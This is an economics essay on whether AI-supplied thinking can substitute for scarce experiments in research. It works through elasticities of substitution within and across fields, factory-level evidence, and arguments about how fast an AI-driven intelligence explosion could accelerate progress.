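# Field-level and aggregate substitution between thinking and experiments in research

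## Thinking and experiments as inputs to research

Scientific research uses two broad inputs, thinking and experiments. Thinking includes theorising, writing code, proving theorems and analysing data. Experimental work includes running trials, taking measurements and waiting for telescope time. Artificial intelligence is lowering the cost of thinking much faster than the cost of experiments, so economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how far abundant thinking can make up for scarce experiments. For example, they ask how much faster research would go if AI made thinking a thousand times more plentiful while laboratories, trials and telescopes stayed as they are.

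DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks nearly the same question in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but only two of those fit the instrument schedule. A thousand times more agents would lengthen the first list and probably improve the choice of the six, but the instrument would still have room for only two. Pure mathematics has no such queue, because a computer can both produce ideas and run the decisive checks on them. DeBardeleben cites as an example the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of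 roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

The gain from extra thinking therefore varies by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence", a term from an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

### Complements, substitutes and the elasticity between them

Cognition here means the thinking done in research, whether by people or AI systems. Experiments means contact with the world that thinking cannot supply. When a baker works out why yesterday's loaf came out flat, she is doing cognition, and when she bakes another loaf, she is running an experiment. Thinking faster does not shorten the three hours the dough needs.

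The same chip can supply thinking, by running an AI researcher, or an experiment, by training a trial model to find out whether an idea works. The training run counts as an experiment because nobody knows its result until it finishes.

Two inputs are complements when more of one does little good without more of the other, as with delivery vans and drivers. They are substitutes when one can largely take over the other's job, as gas and electric heating can. Most pairs fall between these extremes, and economists measure how substitutable they are with the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) introduced independently, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one per cent. If vans become 10 per cent cheaper relative to drivers,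 a delivery firm raises its ratio of vans to drivers by about 5 per cent when the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 20 per cent when it is 2. Inputs count as complements when the elasticity is below 1 and as substitutes when it is above 1.

The dividing line is 1 because that is where the share of the firm's budget spent on vans switches from falling to rising as vans get cheaper. With an elasticity below 1, the firm buys more vans, but not enough to offset the lower price, so their share of the budget shrinks. Above 1, their share grows. The research group Epoch AI gives an industry as an example of each case. Farming became vastly more productive and shrank to 1 to 2 per cent of the US economy, since well-fed people want other things. Powered looms made British textiles much cheaper during the Industrial Revolution, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy. Studies often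 use an elasticity of about 0.5 between food and all other goods.

Thinking can save experiments even if cognition and experiments are complements. Better design gets more out of each trial, and a laboratory can use a good theory to decide which trials to skip. An elasticity of 0.5 is consistent with these savings and implies only that they become harder to find as the amount of thinking increases.

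### The ceiling for a single field

Economists usually describe a pair of inputs like this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. In words: raise the amount of each input to some power, take a weighted average of the two, and then undo the power. The choice of power fixes how far a plentiful input can compensate for a scarce one. In symbols, for one research field:

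Y = [a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the field's rate of progress, C the amount of cognition and E the amount of experiments, each scaled to equal 1 today. The field-level elasticity, σ, is the elasticity of substitution between cognition and experiments within the field. If the field spends its money efficiently, the weight a equals the cognition share, which is the fraction of the field's research cost that pays for cognition today.

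When σ is below 1, the power ρ is negative, and a number raised to a negative power gets smaller as the number grows. Adding cognition therefore shrinks the term a · C^ρ towards zero. Once the term is close to zero, more cognition makes little difference. The experiments term does not change, so the rate of progress levels off at (1 − a)^(1/ρ). This is the field's ceiling, the highest rate of progress reachable when cognition grows without limit and experiments stay fixed. The ceiling limits only the speed of progress, so knowledge keeps accumulating.

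Take a field with σ = 0.5 and a cognition share of 0.3. Then ρ = −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.3/C + 0.7/E)

One can read this as a timetable for a ten-month project, with three months spent thinking and seven spent on experiments. If the thinking goes twice as fast, the project takes eight and a half months, so the pace rises to 1.18 times today's. A tenfold speedup in thinking raises the pace to 1.37 times today's. A thousandfold speedup raises it to just under 1.43, close to the limit of 1/0.7 that infinitely fast thinking would reach. The first doubling therefore delivers about two fifths of the maximum possible gain. Jones notes that this is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which describes how the slow components of a system come to dominate its speed.

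The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Keeping the cognition share at 0.3 and experiments fixed, the formula gives these rates of progress, as multiples of today's:

| Field-level elasticity (σ) | With 1,000 times the cognition | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 7.9 | none |
| 2 | 104 | none |

The ceiling also rises with cognition's share of a field's costs. At σ = 0.5, a field where cognition makes up 95 per cent of costs has a ceiling of 20 times today's pace, compared with 1.43 times for the field above.

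All these figures hold the quantity of experiments fixed. Jones instead holds the research budget fixed, which gives a higher ceiling because money no longer needed for thinking can buy experiments. In the worked case, moving the whole budget into experiments would raise both their quantity and the ceiling by a factor of 1/0.7, taking the ceiling from 1.43 to about 2.04. In his own example, machines account for a third of research cost, and making all of them infinitely productive gives 2.25 times today's pace. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because the rest is done by equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, the figure falls to 1.44. (The closeness to 1.43 is a coincidence.) The size of the budget effect depends on whether extra money can buy extra experiments, since it can pay for more laboratory benches but can't shorten a five-year follow-up of patients.

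### How well anyone knows the field-level elasticity

The value of 0.5 in the worked case has some support. Jones reports that his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields, found complementarity in every field, at a strength equivalent to σ of about 0.5 in the median field. But those estimates come from differences among the people on a team. They measure how much one weak contributor lowers a joint result, and applying the number to thinking and laboratory time requires a further assumption.

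The best direct attempt to measure this substitution concerns AI research, where the experiments are computing runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's ratio of research computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted experiments as raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make thinking and experiments strong substitutes. When they instead counted experiments as runs near the size of the company's largest models, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher over those years, while a single near-frontier run became more expensive as frontier models rapidly grew.

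I would put little weight on either number alone. The data cover only 27 company-years, and both estimates assume that research computing is a constant third of training computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive and ask AI companies to publish what they spend on experimental computing, by domain and over time. The two estimates do show that an elasticity can't be interpreted without defining what counts as one experiment.

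Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the usual estimates of substitution between labour and capital come from settings where the ratio of the two varies by about a factor of two. A thousandfold change lies far outside that range, and economists favour the CES form largely because it is mathematically convenient. Forethought adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because producers eventually invent methods suited to whatever has become abundant. The middle column of the table above therefore extrapolates far beyond the data, and the argument that a ceiling exists is stronger than the case for any particular height.

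### Field-level, cross-field and aggregate elasticity

The discussion so far concerns a single field working on its own questions. Research as a whole can also respond to cheap thinking by doing more of the research that consists mostly of thinking. Describing that response requires two more elasticities.

The cross-field elasticity, ε, measures how easily the output of one field can replace the output of another in overall progress. If rapid progress in algorithms can make up for a slow decade in cancer treatment, ε is high. The aggregate elasticity is the elasticity of substitution between cognition and experiments for research as a whole, after effort has moved between fields.

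Research as a whole can substitute cognition for experiments even if no individual field does. Suppose the only fields are mathematics, which uses almost nothing but cognition, and clinical medicine, which needs a fixed number of trials for every idea. Each field uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is zero in both. If cognition becomes cheap, mathematics becomes much cheaper relative to medicine, and funders may choose to buy more of it. If they do, research as a whole uses more cognition per experiment than before, and the aggregate elasticity is above zero, although neither field has replaced any experiments with thought. The size of the aggregate elasticity depends on how much the two fields' input proportions differ and on how willing people are to accept more mathematics in place of medicine.

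Measuring one of these elasticities therefore does not determine the others. A careful study of drug laboratories could estimate σ for drug research, but it could not be used to estimate ε, which depends on what people want from science and on how the results of different fields combine. An estimate for research as a whole mixes substitution within fields with movement between them.

Economists studying factories met the same difficulty long ago. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimated the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.5 within individual US manufacturing plants and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Production shifting between plants accounted for about a third of the substitution in the sector. The paper also cites a 1955 result by Hendrik Houthakker that an economy can behave as though its elasticity were 1 even if none of its individual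 units can substitute at all. The gap between unit-level and aggregate elasticity depends on how much the mix of inputs varies between units and on the demand for each product. The next section gives the formula relating them.

Country-level estimates suggest that research labour and research capital are complements. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure output and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024) also favours complements, and attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in US ideas since the early 1960s to growth in inputs other than labour. Labour and capital correspond only loosely to thinking and experiments, because research capital includes the computers that people think with and research labour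 includes the technicians who run experiments. The estimates are also aggregates, so they can't be used as the value of σ for a single field such as chemistry, and they might not hold if AI shifted effort between fields on a scale not seen in the past fifty years.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a shift of effort would loosen the limit that experiments place on overall progress. Some expect that it would, because cheap cognition can be applied to mathematics, software and theory, where experiments impose few limits, and may reduce the number of experiments other fields need. Others, including Jones, expect the slow experimental fields to hold back overall progress, because people need what those fields produce and will not accept more of something else instead.

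## Why all of science can be more flexible than any single field

Economists have a formula for how much flexibility an industry gains when production shifts between factories that use capital and labour in different proportions. The same formula applies when effort shifts between research fields such as mathematics and clinical medicine.

### A 1 per cent fall in the cost of thinking

An invented research system has two fields and a fixed total budget. Mathematics spends $90 million a year on cognition and $10 million on experiments, mostly large computing runs that test conjectures, so its cognition share is 0.9. Clinical medicine spends $30 million on cognition and $70 million on experiments, so its share is 0.3. The field-level elasticity σ is 0.5 in both fields, which makes thinking and experiments complements in each, and the cross-field elasticity ε is 2. The price of cognition then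 falls by 1 per cent, while the price of experiments stays the same.

The cost of producing a given amount of mathematics falls by 0.9 per cent, since cognition accounts for nine tenths of it. The cost of medicine falls by 0.3 per cent. (Each field can save a little more by changing its mix of inputs, but the extra saving is negligible for a small price change.) Mathematics has therefore become 0.6 per cent cheaper relative to medicine.

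Funders react to the new relative cost. With ε at 2, they raise the ratio of mathematics to medicine by 1.2 per cent, twice the change in cost. Each unit of mathematics now costs less, so spending on mathematics rises by only 0.6 per cent relative to medicine, which means that about $300,000 a year moves across. Meanwhile researchers in each field raise their own ratio of cognition to experiments by 0.5 per cent, because σ is 0.5. The changes add up as follows:

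| | Cognition used | Experiments used | Ratio of cognition to experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.25% | +0.75% | +0.50% |
| Clinical medicine | +0.35% | −0.15% | +0.50% |
| Both together | +1.02% | −0.04% | +1.06% |

The ratio of cognition to experiments rises about twice as much for the whole system as it does in either field. Mathematics uses far more cognition per experiment than medicine, so its growth raises the overall ratio. For the same reason, a country's average income can grow faster than income in any of its regions if people move to the richer regions.

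In this example, thinking and experiments are complements within both fields, but the aggregate elasticity is 1.06, so they are weak substitutes for research as a whole.

### The formula and the spread index

For any number of fields, the result is:

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ)σ + χε

χ = Σω(a − ā)² / [ā(1 − ā)]

Here ω is a field's share of research spending, a is its cognition share, and ā is the average cognition share across fields, weighted by spending. The sum runs over all fields. The spread index χ measures how much cognition shares differ across fields.

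Oberfield and Raval derive the formula for manufacturing plants by tracking the equivalent of ā, the share of total spending that goes to one of the two inputs. In research terms, suppose the price of cognition falls by a small fraction δ relative to the price of experiments.

- Inside a field, the cognition share changes by (σ − 1)·a(1 − a)·δ. When σ is below 1 this is a fall.
- A field's share of spending changes by (ε − 1)·(a − ā)·ω·δ. When ε is above 1, money moves toward fields with more cognition than average.
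- For research as a whole, ā changes by (aggregate elasticity − 1)·ā(1 − ā)·δ. This simply restates the definition of the aggregate elasticity in terms of spending.

The change in ā must equal the changes inside fields plus the effect of the shift in spending between them:

(aggregate elasticity − 1)·ā(1 − ā) = (σ − 1)·Σω·a(1 − a) + (ε − 1)·Σω(a − ā)²

The two sums on the right-hand side add up to ā(1 − ā), so dividing the equation by that total turns them into the weights 1 − χ and χ, which gives the formula.

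The spread index χ measures how much knowing a research dollar's field helps in guessing whether it pays for thinking or for experiments. For a dollar picked at random, χ is the fraction of the uncertainty, measured as variance, that knowing the field removes. If every field has the same cognition share, knowing the field doesn't help, so χ is 0. Cheaper cognition then gives no field a cost advantage, and the aggregate elasticity equals σ. If every field uses only thinking or only experiments, the field determines what the dollar pays for, so χ is 1. All substitution then happens between fields, and the aggregate elasticity equals ε.

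In the example, the average cognition share is 0.6, and each field's share differs from it by 0.3. The index is therefore 0.09 divided by 0.24, or 0.375, and the formula gives 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 2 = 1.06.

This result depends a good deal on equal budgets. If mathematics receives only 10 per cent of research spending and everything else stays the same, the average cognition share drops to 0.36, χ drops to 0.14, and the aggregate elasticity is 0.71, so thinking and experiments remain complements for research as a whole. The fields differ as much as before, and funders are just as willing to substitute between them, but a field with a tenth of the money has to grow by a large percentage before it changes the overall mix much.

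### Fields with different elasticities and experiments of different kinds

When σ differs between fields, the general version of the formula replaces it with a weighted average of the fields' elasticities, where each field's weight is proportional to ω·a(1 − a). The value of a(1 − a) is largest when a field splits its money evenly between the two inputs and approaches zero when nearly all of it goes to one. With equal budgets, medicine has 70 per cent of the weight and mathematics 30 per cent. If mathematics receives only a tenth of spending, its weight falls below 5 per cent. A high σ in a field that is almost pure thought therefore adds little flexibility to the whole, because the field has few experiments to replace.

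The formula can also be applied at successive levels, as Oberfield and Raval do for plants within an industry and then for industries within manufacturing. In research, an estimate of σ for all of biology would already include movement between its branches, such as from field ecology to bioinformatics. Combining that estimate with a spread index calculated across the branches would count the same movement twice.

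Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, derive the same weighted average for competitive producers and allow any value of ε. In Oberfield and Raval's model, plants set their own prices, which only makes sense if ε is above 1. Baqaee and Farhi's version is therefore safer for research, where the outputs of different fields may well be complements.

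They also find that, with two inputs, it makes no difference whether one starts from a change in prices or quantities. This is useful because most questions about AI concern a growing quantity of thinking. An aggregate elasticity of 1.06 means that if AI raises the ratio of thinking to experiments by 1.06 per cent, thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to experiments.

With three or more inputs, the elasticity between two of them generally depends on which price changes, so a single number no longer describes the pair. Baqaee and Farhi also prove that economists can merge several inputs into one only in special cases, where each of the merged inputs is equally substitutable for any given input outside the group. Nights on a telescope and patients in a drug trial almost certainly don't meet that condition. Counting both as "experiments" is an approximation that ignores the possibility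 that thought replaces one much more easily than the other.

### How the direction of the shift depends on ε

The aggregate elasticity always lies between σ and ε, so differences between fields make research as a whole more flexible only if ε is larger than σ. When the price of cognition falls, money moves toward thought-intensive fields only if ε is above 1. The table below again assumes equal budgets for mathematics and medicine, with σ at 0.5, and shows the effect of a 1 per cent fall in that price for three values of ε. The inputs column applies to both cognition and experiments.

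| Cross-field elasticity (ε) | Inputs used in mathematics, relative to medicine | Spending on mathematics, relative to medicine | Aggregate elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.15% | −0.45% | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | +0.15% | −0.15% | 0.59 |
| 2 | +0.90% | +0.60% | 1.06 |

**When ε is below σ, inputs flow toward experiment-intensive fields**, even though mathematics gains most from cheap thinking. In the extreme case, ε is zero, so society wants mathematics and medicine in fixed proportions and has no use for extra mathematics on its own. To produce the same output as before, mathematics needs only 0.05 per cent more cognition and can give up 0.45 per cent of its experiments. Medicine needs 0.35 per cent more cognition and can give up only 0.15 per cent of its experiments. Mathematics has the easier adjustment, so the inputs it can spare go to medicine. The aggregate elasticity is then 0.31,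 lower than in either field.

**When ε is between σ and 1, inputs flow toward thought-intensive fields but those fields' share of spending falls.** Mathematics, for example, absorbs a growing fraction of the world's thinking and experiments, but a shrinking fraction of the research budget because thinking has become so cheap. Science would therefore appear to be moving away from mathematics if measured by grant budgets and toward it if measured by hours of human and AI thinking, and both measurements would be correct. The aggregate elasticity is higher than σ here, but it cannot reach 1 because it is an average of σ and ε, which are both below 1.

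When ε is above 1, spending shifts toward thought-intensive fields along with the inputs. This shift is necessary for the aggregate elasticity to exceed 1, but the effect of reallocation, χ(ε − 1), must also outweigh the effect of complementarity within fields, (1 − χ)(1 − σ). That requires ε above about 1.8 if the fields have equal budgets, and above about 4.1 if mathematics receives a tenth of spending.

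The value of ε for real research fields is a separate empirical question. Under the formula, the same two fields produce aggregate elasticities from 0.31 to above 1 as ε varies, so we can conclude very little from a general belief that science is flexible.

### Houthakker, Sato and Jones

Houthakker showed in 1955 that rigid units can add up to a flexible economy. In his model, as Baqaee and Farhi describe it, an economy consists of many small production units, each with limited capacity. Every unit needs fixed amounts of two inputs per item and operates only if the item's price covers the cost of those inputs. When one input becomes cheaper, no unit changes its recipe, but units that use a lot of that input and previously could not cover their costs start production.

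Houthakker assumed that the units' efficiency in using each input follows a Pareto distribution. Vilfredo Pareto found this long-tailed pattern in incomes. Among people who earn more than some high amount, the fraction who earn at least 5 per cent more than that is the same whatever the amount. Under this assumption, the aggregate elasticity is exactly 1, and each input receives a constant share of income whatever its price.

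Research funders similarly pass over some projects that need a year of analysis for each day of instrument time, because analysis is expensive. Once analysis is cheap, those projects become worth doing, even if none of them can change its ratio of analysis to instrument time. This shift toward projects that need more analysis can happen within a single field as well as between fields.

The exact value of 1 comes from the assumed distribution. In 1968 Levhari worked out which distributions give other constant elasticities, and a year later Sato extended his results to units that can themselves substitute one input for another. In 1975 Sato derived the weighted-average formula for an economy with two goods. Oberfield and Raval extended the formula to many plants in many industries and measured the spread of input mixes directly, without assuming a particular distribution.

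Charles Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, applies a related idea to a single producer. (He is not the Jones whose work on AI and research budgets appears above.) He treats a production technique as a recipe that is designed for one ratio of inputs and works badly at others. A producer who suddenly has far more of one input does better by switching recipes. The long-run elasticity then depends mainly on which recipes people have discovered, and much less on how flexible each recipe is. If new recipes are independent draws from Pareto distributions, the long-run elasticity is 1.

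The working-paper version, Jones (2004), includes a simulation that tests how much the flexibility of each technique matters. Every technique had an elasticity of 0.5, and each of 1,000 runs had about 500 techniques to choose from. If the long-run elasticity is 1, the logarithm of output should rise linearly with the logarithm of capital, with a slope of one third under the chosen settings. The simulated slope was 0.325.

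In research, this mechanism raises σ itself. If thinking were almost free, a chemist who now makes and tests each promising molecule might develop a protocol that analyses a million molecules for every one it makes. Fields whose current methods are rigid could therefore become more flexible over the years, but only after someone finds the new methods.

How much more flexible all of science is than a single field depends again on the distribution of ideas. Jones cites German and US data showing that the values of the most valuable patents follow a Pareto distribution, although a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, seems to fit the full range of patents better. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, extends Jones's model to draws that are not independent and finds that the aggregate production function can be CES, with an elasticity of substitution that need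 not be 1.

Oberfield and Raval reach a compatible conclusion from a different model, in which innovators respond to input prices. If the aggregate elasticity starts below 1, innovation moves it closer to 1 but never past it. In both Jones's model and theirs, better techniques can make two inputs less complementary without turning them into substitutes. An aggregate elasticity above 1 would have to come from something else, such as reallocation between fields with a high ε.

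### The evidence from US factories

Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole by putting measured values into the weighted-average formula. Their main source is the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. An annual survey of about 50,000 plants adds detail on what plants spend.

The plant-level elasticity comes from Raval (2018), *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology*, which compares plants in the same industry across parts of the United States with different wages. Where wages are 10 per cent higher, plants spend roughly 5 to 7 per cent less on capital for each dollar of wages, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5. If capital and labour were good substitutes, plants in high-wage areas would replace enough workers with machines to shift their spending toward capital. For most individual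 industries, the estimates lie between 0.15 and 0.75.

High wages might reflect unusual local technology, and the comparison would then mix the effects of the two. Raval therefore repeated the analysis using only wage differences that arise from other causes. For example, workers accept lower pay in places with a pleasant climate, and wages rise where the main local industries are growing nationally. The results were similar. Wage gaps between areas also last for decades, so the estimates measure how plants respond in the long run.

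Raval also found that plants in the same industry differ widely in how they divide spending between capital and labour. In ready-mixed concrete, capital's share of that spending is most commonly a little over 20 per cent, but at many plants it is below 10 per cent or above 30 per cent. In the median industry, the capital share of a plant at the 90th percentile is almost four times that of a plant at the 10th.

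Despite these differences, the spread index is small. Oberfield and Raval find that it averages about 0.1 among plants in the same industry and is below 0.2 in every industry. Across industries it is 0.07. The index squares each plant's distance from the average, so moderate differences add little to it.

In 1987, the plant-level elasticity was about 0.44. Customers switched readily between plants in the same industry, with demand elasticities of 3 to 7. But materials made up about half of plants' costs, which dampened the effect of wages on their prices. After adjusting for materials, the value used for ε averaged 2.9. The formula then gives 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.69, close to Oberfield and Raval's average of 0.68 across industries. Demand between industries had an elasticity of only about 1, and the estimate for all of manufacturing was 0.72.

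By 2007 the estimate had fallen to 0.54. About half the decline came from customers becoming less willing to switch between plants, so the aggregate elasticity can change even over a couple of decades.

These figures assume a fixed set of plants. When Oberfield and Raval allow plants to open and close, they can only place the aggregate elasticity within a range, on average 0.35 to 0.65, that lies entirely below 1.

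In *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2020) check the method against a more direct one. They add up the plants in each narrowly defined industry and local area, then estimate the elasticity from the totals. This gives 0.45 to 0.7, close to the industry-level results from the formula. The same approach fails when they add up all manufacturing in each area. The estimates are then above 1 if areas are weighted equally, and near zero or negative if they are weighted by output. This is probably because areas have different mixes of industries. Direct estimates for research as a whole could go wrong in the same way if countries or periods differ in their mix of fields.

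The appendix also has a case where reallocation adds almost nothing. Capital's share is 0.35 in US manufacturing and 0.36 in services, so the spread index between the two sectors is about 0.0001. Raising the elasticity between manufacturing and services from 0 to 0.5 makes no visible difference to the result for the whole economy.

### From factories to research

The factory studies support the general method. Substitution differs between individual plants and the aggregate, and the formula predicts the difference well enough to match direct estimates where those are reliable. The value of 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't carry over to research, because it depends on a spread index and a cross-plant elasticity, and there is no reason to expect their equivalents in research to have the same values.

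Fields of research probably differ from one another more than factories do. Oberfield and Raval calculate that for the spread index to reach 0.4, a tenth of plants would need capital shares above 0.83 and another tenth would need shares below 0.02. No US industry comes close to that. Pure mathematics and large clinical trials might differ that much, although the spread index for research also depends on how much money each field receives. If the index is larger for research, reallocation matters more than it does in manufacturing, raising the aggregate elasticity if ε is above σ and lowering it if ε is below σ.

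The high elasticities between plants are a poor guide to ε because concrete from two nearby plants is nearly interchangeable, while a theorem can't replace a vaccine. Demand between whole industries is a closer comparison, with an elasticity of about 1. If ε had that value, the aggregate elasticity for research would be 0.69 with equal budgets and 0.57 with mathematics at a tenth of spending, so thinking and experiments would remain complements in both cases. Even this comparison is loose, because shoppers choose between industries according to what they want to consume, and the value of a scientific field also depends on what it contributes to other fields.

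Research funders also may not respond to costs as markets do. When a plant's costs fall, its prices tend to fall and customers notice. Progress in a field like topology has no market price. Governments and foundations set budgets for fields through politics, habit and peer review, and a mathematician cannot quickly become a virologist. If funders keep every field's share of the budget fixed, the outcome is the same as if ε were 1, regardless of what society would gain from a shift. Factories adjust slowly too. Following individual plants over time, Oberfield and Raval estimate a short-run elasticity of 0.21 within plants and a long-run elasticity of 0.34.

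Equipment is harder to move between fields than money. In the worked example, mathematics uses 0.75 per cent more experiments while medicine uses slightly fewer, which assumes that resources such as hospital beds can be converted into computing clusters. A funder can approximate this over several years by replacing less of one kind of equipment and buying more of another, but within a single year most equipment stays where it is and mainly cognition can move between fields.

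AI could also lower the cost of thinking by far more than the wage differences behind Raval's estimates, and the formula gives the elasticity only at the present mix of fields. As thinking gets cheaper, each field's cognition share and share of spending change, which changes χ. An aggregate elasticity of 1.06 for the first 1 per cent fall in cost is therefore a poor guide to the elasticity for the hundredth such fall.

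## The case that effort will shift and the experimental limit will loosen

Several writers on AI expect research to speed up enormously as AI makes thinking abundant, even if experiments stay scarce. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest version of this case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think the decade after AI systems match human researchers will more likely than not bring as much technological progress as a century at today's pace.

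### Progress as an average across fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be uneven. Fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation would gain most, while drug development and high-energy particle physics would gain less because their experiments are slow or expensive. They argue that the slow fields would not set the overall pace, because overall progress at any moment is an average across fields. If mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology moved fast enough, there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

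On this view, science as a whole can make great progress even if some fields make none, because the slowest field doesn't limit the others.

Recent experience supports the claim that AI speeds up some fields much more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes rapid progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In mathematics, AI systems went from medal-level performance at school Olympiads to steadily producing new proofs on open research problems. Researchers in other sciences can expect a similar acceleration only if they remove bottlenecks in validation, such as the slow recruitment of patients for clinical trials.

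It is harder to show that results in the fast fields can make up for missing results in the slow ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, so one can't simply add up the averages from successive moments. If the cross-field elasticity ε is below 1, mathematics' weight in the average keeps falling as the field speeds up. The argument therefore works only if ε is around 1 or higher, and they give no estimate.

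They also expect the slow fields to speed up somewhat. If experiments are the scarce input, spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results becomes worthwhile. Researchers could also reanalyse existing data, and in some fields simulate instead of experimenting. Funders would have a strong incentive to pay for more laboratories, and people whose thinking AI had replaced could help run them until robots took over.

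### The allowance for experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model to estimate how much research effort a century in a decade would require:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the exponent of −2.4 for ideas becoming harder to find. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold because of the duplication. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent today, to sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Together, the initial jump and ten years of this growth increase research effort about 620-fold.

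They allow for experiments by splitting research effort into cognition, C, and physical inputs, P, which cover equipment and manual work:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of US research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, a 600-fold rise in research effort takes about 9,300 times as much cognition. In their main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse use round numbers: a 1,000-fold increase in cognition if experiments cause no drag, and a further tenfold increase, making 10,000-fold, if they do. They expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (They later give the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which doesn't match that growth rate.)

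This formula for S is the CES function with an elasticity of 1, the lowest value at which there is no ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a source for the 0.7 but assume the elasticity, and their conclusion is very sensitive to it. The table below shows research effort, as a multiple of today's, for other elasticities, with the weight on cognition kept at 0.7 and physical inputs held fixed.

| Aggregate elasticity | 10,000 times the cognition | 10 million times the cognition | Ceiling |
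|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 105 | 123 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 2,600 | 51,000 |
| 1 | 630 | 79,000 | none |

If the aggregate elasticity is below about 0.84, no amount of cognition alone can raise research effort 600-fold. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimate 0.7 to 0.8 for US research labour and capital, which is below that threshold, although labour and capital only loosely match thinking and experiments. But with an elasticity of 0.8 and ten million times the cognition, a moderate increase in experiments, to 6.5 times as many, would be enough to reach 600-fold.

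MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident about experiments that have to happen one after another. In another footnote, they try a model in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that, under those assumptions, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

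### Several routes to better AI

Tom Davidson makes a similar argument about AI research in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks. He asks whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra thinking would soon stop helping.

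Davidson says this objection treats AI research as a "weakest link" process, in which progress stalls if either input stalls. He offers a "strongest link" alternative, in which only one of several routes to progress has to work. Companies might extrapolate from small training runs, design much better experiments, use models to generate better training data, or build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Each route has its own elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, and developers will end up using the most favourable one. For example, suppose the shortage of chips limits one route to 1.4 times today's pace and another to 30 times. AI research could then go 30 times as fast if either route is enough, but only 1.4 times as fast if it needs both.

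The routes play the same role here as fields do in science as a whole, and Davidson in effect assumes that ε between them is very high. This assumption is more plausible for AI research than for all of science, because a company that wants a more capable model may not care how it gets one. But Davidson doesn't estimate the elasticity of any single route or show that one route could sustain progress alone. For example, improving the scaffolding around a fixed model might soon stop producing gains.

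It is unclear whether companies can extrapolate from small training runs. Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI research would depend less on computing power if they could. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

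Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips can run has fallen over the past ten years. He thinks algorithmic progress would have slowed if it depended on such experiments. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because when two inputs are strong complements, the scarcer one limits progress, and for much of that decade the scarcer input may have been researchers. Experiments could still become the limit once AI makes thinking abundant.

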